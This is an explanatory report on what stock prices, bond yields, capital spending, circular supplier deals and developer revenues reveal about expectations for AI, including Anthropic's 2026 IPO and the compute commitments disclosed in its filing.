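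US authorities have acted against the most blatant false claims about AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. Three months later it charged the founder of Joonko, a start-up that claimed to use AI for recruitment, with defrauding investors. In 2025 prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $40 million. They alleged that workers in the Philippines completed purchases that the app supposedly made with AI. These cases show that false AI claims can attract money, but they are too few to show how common such claims are.

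Announcing a new line of business can still raise a company's share price, as adding ".com" to its name once did. In April 2026 the struggling shoe company Allbirds announced that it would move into AI. Its market value rose from $21 million to $148 million in a day, and in June it renamed itself Smartbird. Buyers could hardly have known much about an AI business that didn't exist yet, though they might have thought a listed company with a new plan was worth more than a failing shoe business.

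### A gloomy story about powerful AI

Stories about AI can also push share prices down. In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published an imagined account of a crisis in 2028 in which AI improves so quickly that many highly paid office workers lose their jobs and can't pay their mortgages, and share prices collapse.

Millions of people saw the report, and it contributed to a fall in the S&P 500 on 23 February. Investors sold shares in companies that AI might harm, including IBM and the software company Datadog. Shares in the supermarket chain Kroger and the bleach maker Clorox rose. Investors were also worrying about tariffs that day, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the report caused.

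Citrini's scenario may have given investors good reason to change their minds about what companies were worth, even though it contained few new facts and the episode looks like a story moving prices by itself. A scenario can draw attention to a consequence that investors had overlooked.

The scenario works only if AI becomes extremely capable. An investor convinced by it would become more confident that AI will matter and less willing to own shares in many companies. So when share prices fall after a gloomy story about AI, investors may be selling because they expect AI to change the economy, not because they doubt that it will.

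## What stock and bond prices say about AI

Share prices can change for many reasons, so economists have looked for patterns that only some of those reasons would explain. Some test whether AI shares have risen the way shares do in a bubble. Others study government bonds, whose payments don't depend on any AI company's profits, so bond prices may reflect how investors expect AI to affect the whole economy.

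### Testing for explosive prices

For most shares, the best guess for tomorrow's price is roughly today's price. A rational bubble behaves differently, because the excess over fundamental value has to keep growing in proportion to its own size. A statistician can look for this by estimating how each day's price, $x_t$, depends on the previous day's:

$$x_t=\mu+\delta x_{t-1}+u_t.$$

Here $\mu$ is a constant and $u_t$ is the part of the price that the previous price doesn't predict. Suppose news pushes a share $10 above where it would otherwise have been. If $\delta$ is 1, we should expect it to stay $10 higher. If $\delta$ is 0.995, the gap shrinks to about $6 after 100 trading days. If $\delta$ is 1.005, the gap grows to about $16 over the same period without any further news. Economists call a price **explosive** when $\delta$ is above 1.

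Estimates of $\delta$ are never exact, so the researcher tests whether the estimate is further above 1 than chance would usually produce. Repeating the test with each new price dates the start and end of an episode. The economists Phillips, Wu and Yu published a version of this method in 2011 and dated the Nasdaq's internet bubble from June 1995 to September 2000.

Their version assumes that a share's daily swings stay about the same size. But AI shares are more volatile in some months than in others, and a few volatile weeks can look like explosive growth. In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) corrected for this by simulating prices that had changing volatility but no bubble, and setting their threshold at a level that only 10% of the simulated results exceeded. When dating episodes, they also required the result to stay above the threshold for two months.

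The correction makes a large difference. For 2022 to 2026, the older method finds explosive prices at 11 of 12 large technology and chip companies, and the corrected method finds them at six. For 2018 to 2020, before the current boom, the older method flags 10 of 11 companies and the corrected one flags only Tesla. Because the older method flags nearly every company in both periods, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and a positive result from it is hardly evidence of a bubble.

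Sarkar and Wells dated these episodes:

| Company | Explosive episode |
|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2020 to March 2021 |
| Nvidia | January to August 2024 |
| TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips | From September 2025, still under way when the data ended |
| Alphabet | From October 2025, still under way |
| Micron, which makes memory chips | From October 2025, still under way |
| Meta, Broadcom, Palantir, ASML | Short or weak episodes |
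| Microsoft, Apple, Amazon | No sustained episode |

The Nasdaq index as a whole showed no significant sign of explosive growth between 2020 and 2026. This fits Wang and Chen's view that prices can be inflated in some parts of the AI industry and not in others.

The individual results are less certain than they look in the table. With 12 companies and a 10% error rate, we would expect about one false alarm. Six detections is well above that, but they aren't independent, because chip companies' shares tend to rise and fall together. The plausible range for $\delta$ also includes 1 for most of the companies and lies entirely above 1 only for Micron, although Sarkar and Wells describe the signals for Alphabet and TSMC as particularly strong. The dates are uncertain too. The Nvidia episode runs from January to August 2024 in their charts but from November 2023 to September 2024 in their discussion.

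Basele, Phillips and Shi had already looked for bubbles in *Speculative Bubbles in the Recent AI Boom* (2025), which covers the Nasdaq and seven of the largest American technology companies. Phillips and Shi had earlier helped develop a test that can find several bubbles in one price series. Sarkar and Wells's method allows only one bubble per company, so it could miss a second one at Nvidia.

### A bubble or a run of good news?

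Even a perfect test for explosive prices couldn't distinguish a bubble from a price rise caused by profits that keep beating expectations. Suppose one company's yearly profit per share rises unexpectedly from $1 to $1.50, then to $2.25 and $3.38, and investors always pay 30 times profit. The share price goes from $30 to $45, $67.50 and about $101. A second company's profit stays at $1, but its share price rises by the same amounts because buyers expect to resell at a higher price. The test uses only prices, so it gives the same result for both.

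Wang and Chen therefore treat these tests as evidence of unstable prices, not as proof that investors are irrational. A researcher could instead test the ratio of price to profit. That test would not flag the first company, but it could wrongly flag a company whose good news was all about future profits. To tell a justified price from a bubble, the researcher needs a model of what the price should be, which brings back the joint hypothesis problem.

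Nvidia shows how hard this is in practice. Sarkar and Wells count it as a success for their method that the episode matches the company's earnings news. They say it began after surprisingly good results in November 2023 and ended after the August 2024 results, when investors were no longer raising their forecasts so quickly. But the timing would look the same if investors were simply learning how profitable Nvidia was. Nvidia's shares also didn't crash afterward. In the same data, they rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, after the supposed collapse.

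The test is a poor guide to when to sell, even if a bubble is real. In Sarkar and Wells's version, the internet bubble starts in April 1995, almost five years before the peak. Anyone who sold then missed a more than fivefold rise in the Nasdaq, which even at its lowest point in 2002 was above its April 1995 level.

### What AI should do to interest rates

Share prices depend on which companies profit from AI. Interest rates might be better evidence of AI's importance, because they depend on how much wealth people expect to have.

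Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. If most people expect this, lenders can charge more, and interest rates rise. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) concludes that either expectation should raise long-term **real interest rates**, which are interest rates minus expected inflation.

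The simplest version of their argument uses a standard equation from growth economics:

$$r=\rho+\frac{g}{\sigma}.$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate, and $g$ is the yearly growth of consumption (what people spend on goods and services). How much people prefer having something now to having it a year later is $\rho$, which includes the chance that they won't be alive to enjoy it, and $\sigma$ is how willing they are to move consumption from one year to another.

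Chow and colleagues set $\rho$ at 1% and $\sigma$ at 1. Consumption growth of 1% a year then gives a real interest rate of 2%, which is fairly realistic. They define transformative AI as AI that raises growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. Growth of 30% would give a real rate of 31%. If growth stayed at 1%, a 5% yearly risk of extinction would raise the rate from 2% to about 7%.

The effect on share prices is harder to predict. Faster growth should raise companies' profits, but the higher interest rate makes those future profits worth less today, and either effect could be larger. A risk of extinction would lower share prices. An investor who expects AI to transform the world might therefore pay more or less for shares than one who doesn't.

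In an earlier online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They took this to mean either that transformative AI was unlikely for several decades or that investors were badly underestimating it.

But investors could think explosive growth quite possible without pushing interest rates very high. Suppose there is some chance that consumption will grow by 30% a year for the next decade, and that otherwise it will grow by 1%. With the same values of $\rho$ and $\sigma$, the real interest rate on a ten-year bond would be:

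| Chance of explosive growth | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 8.5% |
| 90% | 22% |
| 100% | 31% |

The rate rises slowly at first because people value a safe bond mainly for the money it would provide if growth disappointed and they needed it. A 10% chance of the largest economic change in history would add only one percentage point, and heavy government borrowing could easily add as much. Moderate interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth soon, but they only weakly suggest that investors dismiss the possibility.

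Some evidence links growth and interest rates in ordinary times. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, and forecasts for 89 countries. They found that real interest rates tended to be higher when forecasters expected faster growth. Forecasters expected nothing close to 30% growth in any of those countries, so applying the result to transformative AI is a big extrapolation.

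They also list cases where expected growth would not raise interest rates. If people care only about being richer than their neighbours, growth that enriches everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. If AI will create wonderful new things to buy, people may save their money for them. Greater uncertainty about growth can also lower interest rates, because cautious people save more when they might end up poor.

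### Bond yields when new models come out

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so it may be easier to look at how rates change when news about AI arrives. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied how the yields on US government bonds changed around such news. A bond's **yield** is the yearly return a buyer gets by holding it until it is repaid. The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

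Yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later. Much of the fall came in the two or three weeks before a release. That seems early for leaks to explain, though some outsiders get early access to new models.

Andrews and Farboodi then separated good news from bad with the forecasting website Metaculus, where volunteers predict when someone will build a general AI system. The typical forecast moved earlier at the time of 17 of the releases and later at the time of the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group and didn't change significantly around the second.

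To check whether this was luck, they picked random dates 5,000 times, keeping the number in each year the same. Random dates produced yield changes as extreme as the real ones about 4% of the time when measured from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, and 13% of the time with 30 days on either side. A second check, which shifted the whole history of yields backwards and forwards against the release dates, gave 8% and 15%. The result for the good-news releases alone was stronger, at about 1% and 4% with random dates. More than half of the releases came in 2025, so many of these windows overlap. This is decent evidence that bond investors respond to AI news, but a few dozen more releases could still overturn it.

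The fall in yields is puzzling because good news about AI should raise interest rates if investors expect it to speed up growth. Under a simple model like Chow and colleagues', falling yields mean that investors came to expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. To explain the whole fall by growth, each release would have had to cut expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or almost 1.5 points across all 30 releases. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid AI progress made investors that much gloomier about the economy. Andrews and Farboodi also find these numbers surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

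Several economists offered explanations in 2026 for how AI could lower interest rates. Caleb Maresca built a model in which AI makes shareholders rich but leaves other people worse off or less secure. Those people save more in safe bonds, which pushes interest rates down. In the main version, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Ricardo Caballero argues that AI makes rich people richer, and because they save a larger share of their wealth than others do, there is more money to invest.

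Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth makes US government debt safer, because tax revenue rises quickly while most spending barely changes. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the debt's value by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. Investors who expected AI to succeed would therefore accept a lower yield. If this were the main reason for lower yields, insurance against a US government default should get cheaper around good AI news, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in its price.

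Another finding may favour the explanations based on inequality. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, and rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. Open models probably spread the gains from AI more widely, so fewer people would have reason to fear being left behind. But the result rests on a small number of releases, and other readings are possible.

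A change in bond yields is now weak evidence of how much growth investors expect from AI, because economists have explanations for both a rise and a fall. In 2023, a large rise would have looked like the clearest sign that investors took transformative AI seriously. Wachter and Wachter infer from companies' spending, not bond yields, that the companies expect a large boost to growth, but cloud companies and bond investors may disagree.

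### Two weeks in the life of a share

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, priced its initial public offering at $83 a share. The offering raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier share offering, and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, as Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record $81.3 billion IPO triggers public doubts over safety*. About 1,200 institutions applied for shares and more than half got none, according to Brady (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO is a bellwether—and a warning*.

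Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, when the market was already falling. The next day the S&P 500 lost 3.7%, its seventh daily loss in a row, and ended more than 10% below its recent high, which traders call a **correction**. The Nasdaq lost 5.28% and Nvidia 14%, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026). AI shares recovered briefly on 23 November, then fell again, and on 24 November Anthropic traded below its offer price for the first time. Within days it was rising fast, and it gained almost 16% on 30 November alone, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). By the morning of 2 December the price was back near its first-day high, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026).

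| Date | Anthropic's share price |
|---|---:|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 |
| 19 November, highest price | $115.10 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 |
| 25 November, before the US market opened | about $81.90 |
| 2 December, morning | $112.71 |

Anthropic lost 29% of its value, or about $600 billion, in six days, and had regained almost all of it a week later. Nobody's estimate of what AI will do for the world over the next thirty years should change that much in two weeks, but a share price can, because it is very sensitive to small changes in expected growth and the return investors require.

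Anthropic also sold only about 5% of the company in the offering, the same fraction of Palm that 3Com sold in 2000. Selling so few shares tends to produce extreme prices, because a small group of optimists can set the price for the whole company. That may change as existing shareholders become free to sell, a risk that Moadel (2026) raises in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*.

### Why did AI shares fall?

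Reporters gave at least five explanations for November's fall, which have very different implications for AI. Most come from the Associated Press' *AI stocks drag Wall Street lower, S&P 500 slumps 2.6%* (2026) and from Inquisitr.

| Reported cause | Why it would lower AI share prices | Relevance to AI's importance |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation and high interest rates | Future profits are worth less today, and borrowing to build costs more | Little, unless building slows a lot |
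| Midterm elections | Winning candidates wanted more regulation or slower data-centre construction | Could delay AI |
| A scandal at Nvidia | Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left suddenly, and investors doubted how the company was run | Almost none |
| Tariffs and limits on chip exports | Higher costs and fewer foreign customers | Little |
| Doubts about AI spending | Companies may not earn enough to justify what they spend | Some, if the problem is weak demand |

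Price changes on particular days help a little in choosing between these causes. Rising interest rates probably didn't cause the crash on 20 November, because they would normally push bond yields up and homebuilders' shares down. That day the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from 5.04% to 4.93%, and shares in the homebuilder Lennar rose. The Nvidia scandal clearly mattered, because the brief recovery on 23 November followed the news that Huang was returning. But it can't be the whole explanation. Nvidia's rival AMD fell 13.3% on 20 November, when a scandal at Nvidia alone might have helped it, and Anthropic's shares fell on the day Huang's return lifted the others (Moadel 2026, *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*).

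That leaves much to be explained by doubts about spending, elections and export limits, whose effects are hard to separate. The investment manager Richard Saperstein blamed slower construction of data centres, less money for AI projects and slower growth in technology companies' earnings. Lower expectations of AI could cause all three, but local opposition or expensive loans could also cause the first two.

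The evidence from the bond market is inconclusive. The ten-year yield fell on 20 November by about as much as the average drop that Andrews and Farboodi found around AI releases. But in their data yields fell most around good news about AI, while this drop came as AI shares were crashing. Investors may have become less hopeful about growth, or just wanted somewhere safe to put their money.

The crash is a weak test of the explosive-price method too. Micron, which Sarkar and Wells had flagged as in a bubble, fell 13.9% on 20 November, and Nvidia, whose explosive episode they thought had ended in 2024, fell by almost exactly the same amount.

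### How much should a fall change anyone's mind?

Falls of this size are common. Chris Larkin of the broker E*TRADE counted 15 corrections from record highs since 1983, and only five became bear markets (falls of at least 20%). Most of the corrections had nothing to do with whether a new technology worked.

Suppose an autumn like this one has a 30% chance of bringing a correction if AI will matter and a 35% chance if it won't. Someone who was 80% confident before the correction that AI will matter should then be about 77% confident after it. These numbers are guesses, but the correction would be strong evidence only if the ratio between the two chances were much further from 1, and the list of causes gives little reason to think so. People who did take the correction as a sign that AI is overrated should have changed their minds again when Anthropic's shares rebounded.

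Cheaper AI could lower some AI companies' share prices while spreading the use of AI. Ma describes worries that free Chinese models will take Anthropic's customers. If companies can get similar work from a much cheaper model, they will probably use AI for more things while the developers of expensive models earn less, which could lower Anthropic's share price.

Cisco, which makes equipment for computer networks, was briefly the world's most valuable company during the internet boom. It correctly predicted in its advertisements that the internet would change how people work, live, play and learn. According to Brady, Cisco's yearly revenue is now three times what it was in 2000, but the company is worth a third less than at its peak. Investors now pay about 78% less for each dollar of its sales than they did at the peak.

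## Capital spending, debt and circular deals in AI

Company accounts change more slowly than share prices, and they show how much money companies put into AI and where they get it. In October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects during the year. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compares this with their plans in January:

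| Company | January forecast for 2026 | October forecast for 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Amazon's capital spending was $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Its total for 2026 includes robots and satellites, but most of it is for its cloud business, AWS.

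Spending has grown much faster than the cash available to pay for it. The four companies' combined **free cash flow**, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $209.1 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026. Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to −$42.4 billion, even though its operations brought in 29% more cash than the year before. The shortfall therefore comes from spending on construction and chips.

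A company can run short of cash while reporting large profits. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet earned $26.2 billion but had free cash flow of −$9.1 billion. It spent $51.4 billion on capital projects, but accounting rules spread that cost over the years it will use the assets. A European fine and a large purchase of inventory also used up cash that quarter. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion by selling bonds and $12.4 billion by selling shares (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

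According to Bank of America, the five largest cloud companies issued about $121 billion of bonds in the United States in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year over the previous five years.

Some obligations don't appear in the totals for debt or capital spending. Meta owns 20% of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which together should cost $41 billion. Other investors are putting up the remaining $33 billion or so, and Meta will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Alphabet has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases and has another $152 billion of obligations, mostly leases that it has signed but that have not yet started.

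### Whose money is at risk

When a company spends its own profits, its managers are betting shareholders' money on their forecast. The spending is evidence of what the managers believe, but nobody outside the company has to agree with them. Economists have long worried that managers with plenty of spare cash spend it on poor projects, and Meta's losses on the metaverse may be an example.

Lenders can fund a company's AI spending without believing AI will succeed, as long as they expect to be repaid. People who buy Alphabet's bonds can expect repayment from its search advertising even if its AI investments fail, so their willingness to lend is weak evidence about AI's prospects. A loan that only a data centre's income can repay is better evidence, because those lenders must expect customers to pay for the computing. Meta's projects fall in between, because the lenders depend on rent but Meta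 has agreed to pay it.

Borrowing can also make a bad project attractive to its owners. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and has a 40% chance of earning $180 million and a 60% chance of earning nothing. On average it earns $72 million, so a company using its own money should not build it. But suppose the owners set up a separate company, put in $10 million and borrow $90 million at 10% interest. If the project succeeds, they repay $99 million and keep $81 million. If it fails, they lose only their $10 million. On average the owners get back $32.4 million, more than three times what they put in, while the lenders get back $39.6 million of their $90 million.

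Lenders who knew those odds would refuse to lend, so debt leads to this kind of overbuilding only when lenders are too optimistic or someone else guarantees the loan. Debt also makes mistakes more damaging. A company that wastes its own profits becomes less profitable, but one that can't repay its loans may have to sell its chips and buildings cheaply, which lowers the value of other companies' chips and buildings.

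Wachter and Wachter argue that companies are risking bankruptcy. Their argument didn't fit well when the companies were spending spare cash. It fits better now that three of the four have negative free cash flow, although all four could still cut their spending long before they ran out of money.

### Following Amazon's money to Anthropic and back

In a **circular deal**, a supplier funds a customer that then buys the supplier's products. Amazon's deal with Anthropic shows how this works.

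In April 2026 Amazon agreed to buy about $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps tied to milestones for computing capacity. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) summarises these terms from Anthropic's share prospectus. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) reports that Amazon can also choose to invest up to another $5 billion, which brings the possible total to the $25 billion in most headlines. The same month, Anthropic promised to spend at least $110 billion with AWS over ten years.

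Suppose Anthropic spends Amazon's first $5 billion entirely on AWS. Amazon would get its cash back and report $5 billion of revenue as it provided the computing. AWS kept 39% of its sales as operating profit in the third quarter, so at that rate Amazon would report about $1.9 billion of profit on computing that cost it about $3.1 billion to provide. In effect, Amazon would have exchanged that computing for a stake in Anthropic and reported a profit on the exchange.

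Amazon also records a paper gain when Anthropic's value rises. These gains added $9.5 billion to its pre-tax profit in the third quarter of 2025. They bring in no cash until Amazon sells, and they would reverse if Anthropic's value fell.

But even if Amazon provides the full $25 billion and Anthropic spends all of it on AWS, that covers only 23% of the $110 billion Anthropic has promised to spend. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or its other investors.

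Google has a similar arrangement. It bought about $10 billion of shares and offered up to $20 billion more, but it can withhold some of that money if Anthropic's revenue misses agreed targets. This protects Google from funding a customer that nobody else is paying, though Anthropic could lose the money when it needs it most.

The deal most similar to Lucent's and Nortel's loans to their customers is between Anthropic and the chip company Broadcom, which leases equipment to Anthropic and will also lend it money for the rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the notes total $42 billion and that Anthropic can add the 9% interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash. If Anthropic defers $1 billion of rent this way for five years, it will owe $1.54 billion.

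Headlines about circular deals often exaggerate the money involved. In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's chips. The companies never completed that deal, and in February 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion instead.

### What the developers have promised to buy

Anthropic's prospectus gives unusually precise terms for its largest computing deals. The minimums in this table come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the SpaceXAI terms come from Zinner.

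| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can cancel |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
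| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

If Anthropic uses less than the Google or Amazon minimum, it has to pay the difference. The SpaceXAI deal is far less binding, though its headline figure is about as large. Payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month, and the last period in which Anthropic can't cancel ends in March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December 2026 onwards, less than a fifth of the headline figure.

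Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations totaled $900.9 billion by November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The total excludes a further purchase of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic expects to cost $125 billion to $150 billion.

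Anthropic can afford the first year of payments, since it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before its share offering. Its ability to pay in later years depends on growth. Payments until the end of 2030 average about $106 billion a year, and computing took 58% of revenue in the third quarter. To keep computing at that share, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $183 billion a year, or 2.7 times its current pace.

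Anthropic's customers have made far smaller commitments. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many pay for what they use and can leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted future sales. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its computing around a low growth forecast, near the 10th percentile. That would still leave about a one in ten chance of growth falling below the plan, and Anthropic has signed most of its largest deals since then.

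OpenAI's promises are harder to assess because the best-known figures come from announcements, which don't give cancellation terms. In late 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. They included more than $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $38 billion with Amazon. A few months later OpenAI was telling investors that it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. The periods differ, but the gap suggests that much of the $1.4 trillion was planned rather than binding.

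Microsoft's accounts show that at the end of 2025 its business customers had contracts to spend $625 billion with it. OpenAI accounted for about 45% of that, or $281 billion. Anthropic's minimum spending commitment makes up 19% of the roughly $578 billion that AWS customers have promised to spend. A good part of the contracted sales at both Microsoft and AWS therefore depends on the growth of a single AI developer.

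### When supplier finance is sound

Defenders of these deals point out that suppliers in many industries fund their customers. A supplier may understand a young customer's business better than a bank does, and taking shares gives it part of the profits it helps create. The supplier also isn't inventing demand if other customers would buy the same product. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers were taking new AI capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it.

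This defence works only if there is enough **final demand**, meaning purchases by people and businesses that want to use AI and don't rely on AI suppliers for the money. The test is whether the developer could pay its bills with revenue from those customers alone.

Anthropic would have failed this test in the first half of 2025, when it spent about twice its revenue on computing. Investors, including some of its suppliers, had to cover the gap. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by the third quarter of 2026 the company had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Revenue covered about 97% of its operating costs that quarter, and all of them in the previous quarter.

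That is a much stronger position than Winstar and the other telecoms carriers were in. But Anthropic doesn't fully pass the test, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft buy its models as well as supplying it, and some of its other customers may be start-ups spending investors' money. The test also covers only current bills, and Anthropic has promised to pay much larger ones in future.

### What $740 billion of assets has to earn

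A rough calculation shows how much revenue would justify one year of capital spending. It rests on these assumptions, which are simplifications and not company figures:

- The four companies spend $740 billion, all of it on AI.
- Chips and related equipment take 60% ($444 billion) and last five years. Buildings and power connections take 40% ($296 billion) and last twenty.
- Investors require a return of 10% a year before tax.
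- Running costs such as electricity and staff take half of revenue, leaving a margin of 50% to pay for the assets.

The chips lose a fifth of their cost each year, or $88.8 billion, and the buildings lose a twentieth, or $14.8 billion. A 10% return on the full $740 billion adds $74 billion. To cover all three, the assets need to earn about $178 billion after running costs in their first year, which takes about $355 billion of revenue. If the chips last only three years, the revenue needed rises to about $474 billion.

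These are first-year figures. The return that investors need falls as the assets wear out and less of their money is tied up. If revenue from each kind of asset instead stays level throughout its life, the formula for fundamental value gives a lower answer:

| Life of chips | First-year profit needed | First-year revenue needed | Revenue needed if it stays level |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 years | $237 billion | $474 billion | $427 billion |
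| 4 years | $200 billion | $400 billion | $350 billion |
| 5 years | $178 billion | $355 billion | $304 billion |
| 6 years | $163 billion | $326 billion | $273 billion |

The assumed split between chips and buildings is realistic. Alphabet put about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment. The assumed margin may be too low, since AWS keeps 39% of its sales even after depreciation. If running costs took only a third of revenue, the first-year figure would drop from $355 billion to about $266 billion. Some of the revenue also won't look like AI revenue. Meta, for instance, mostly uses AI to sell more advertising, and outsiders can't tell how much it would have sold anyway.

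The larger problem is that the calculation covers only one year of spending. If the companies spend $740 billion a year for five years, they will need about $1.5 trillion in annual revenue by the fifth year, using the level figures and assuming chips last five years. Fitzgerald expects them to spend about $1 trillion in 2027.

By this arithmetic, Amazon's $220 billion of spending in 2026 would need about $106 billion of first-year revenue. Jassy expects AWS to grow by about 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would add about $177 billion to yearly sales that now run at $184 billion. That would be enough for the assets Amazon buys in 2026. But Amazon plans to spend more in 2027, and the two years of assets together would need at least $211 billion, or about $176 billion with a margin of 60%. So Amazon's plan is plausible if AWS grows as fast as Jassy expects, but it leaves little room for slower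 growth or lower margins.

### How long does an AI chip last?

The life of a chip affects reported profits as well as the revenue needed. **Depreciation** is the part of an asset's cost that a company subtracts from its profit each year. Spreading the cost of $444 billion of chips over six years reduces profit by $74 billion a year, and spreading it over three years reduces profit by $148 billion a year. The company spends the same cash either way, so the choice doesn't affect free cash flow.

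Alphabet generally assumes that its servers last six years. In early 2025, Amazon cut its estimate for some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Meta raised its estimate to five and a half years around the same time. The investor Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, argued in November 2025 that two or three years was more realistic. He estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

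Cloud companies answer that customers still want old chips. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, said in 2025 that a customer had renewed an expiring contract for a large batch of H100s, which Nvidia launched in 2022, at a price within 5% of the original. This is direct evidence against a two-year life, but it comes from a company that benefits from long estimates of chip life, and from a time when chips were scarce.

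Both sides may be right under different conditions, because a chip usually stops being worth running long before it breaks. Suppose an old chip rents for $2 an hour and costs 50 cents an hour to run, leaving its owner $1.50. Then a new chip comes out that does four times as much work and rents for $3 an hour. If anyone can get the new chips, the old one is worth a quarter as much to a customer as a new one, so its rent falls to 75 cents an hour, leaving the owner 25 cents. If the new chips are sold out, customers will keep paying much more than 75 cents for the old one.

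Strong demand therefore keeps chips useful for longer, and a slump would shorten their lives. The companies' two most important assumptions, that revenue will be strong and that chips will stay useful for five or six years, would probably fail together. If demand for computing fell enough to cut the useful life of chips from five years to three, their owners would need about a third more revenue just as customers were spending less.

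## Customers, use and measured gains from AI

The companies building data centres are counting on customers who would keep paying for AI if the boom ended. Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales are the best available measure of how many such customers there are.

### What customers pay

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
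| Revenue relative to a year earlier | 12 times | almost 3 times |
| Adjusted operating result | 15% of revenue | −109% of revenue |

Anthropic's figures come from its share prospectus, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's come from investor documents, which the Wall Street Journal described and 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) summarises. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) gives the comparison with a year earlier. Both adjusted results exclude shares given to employees as pay.

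Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. In dollars, the increase fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Rijo reports that Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion spent on short-term computing contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

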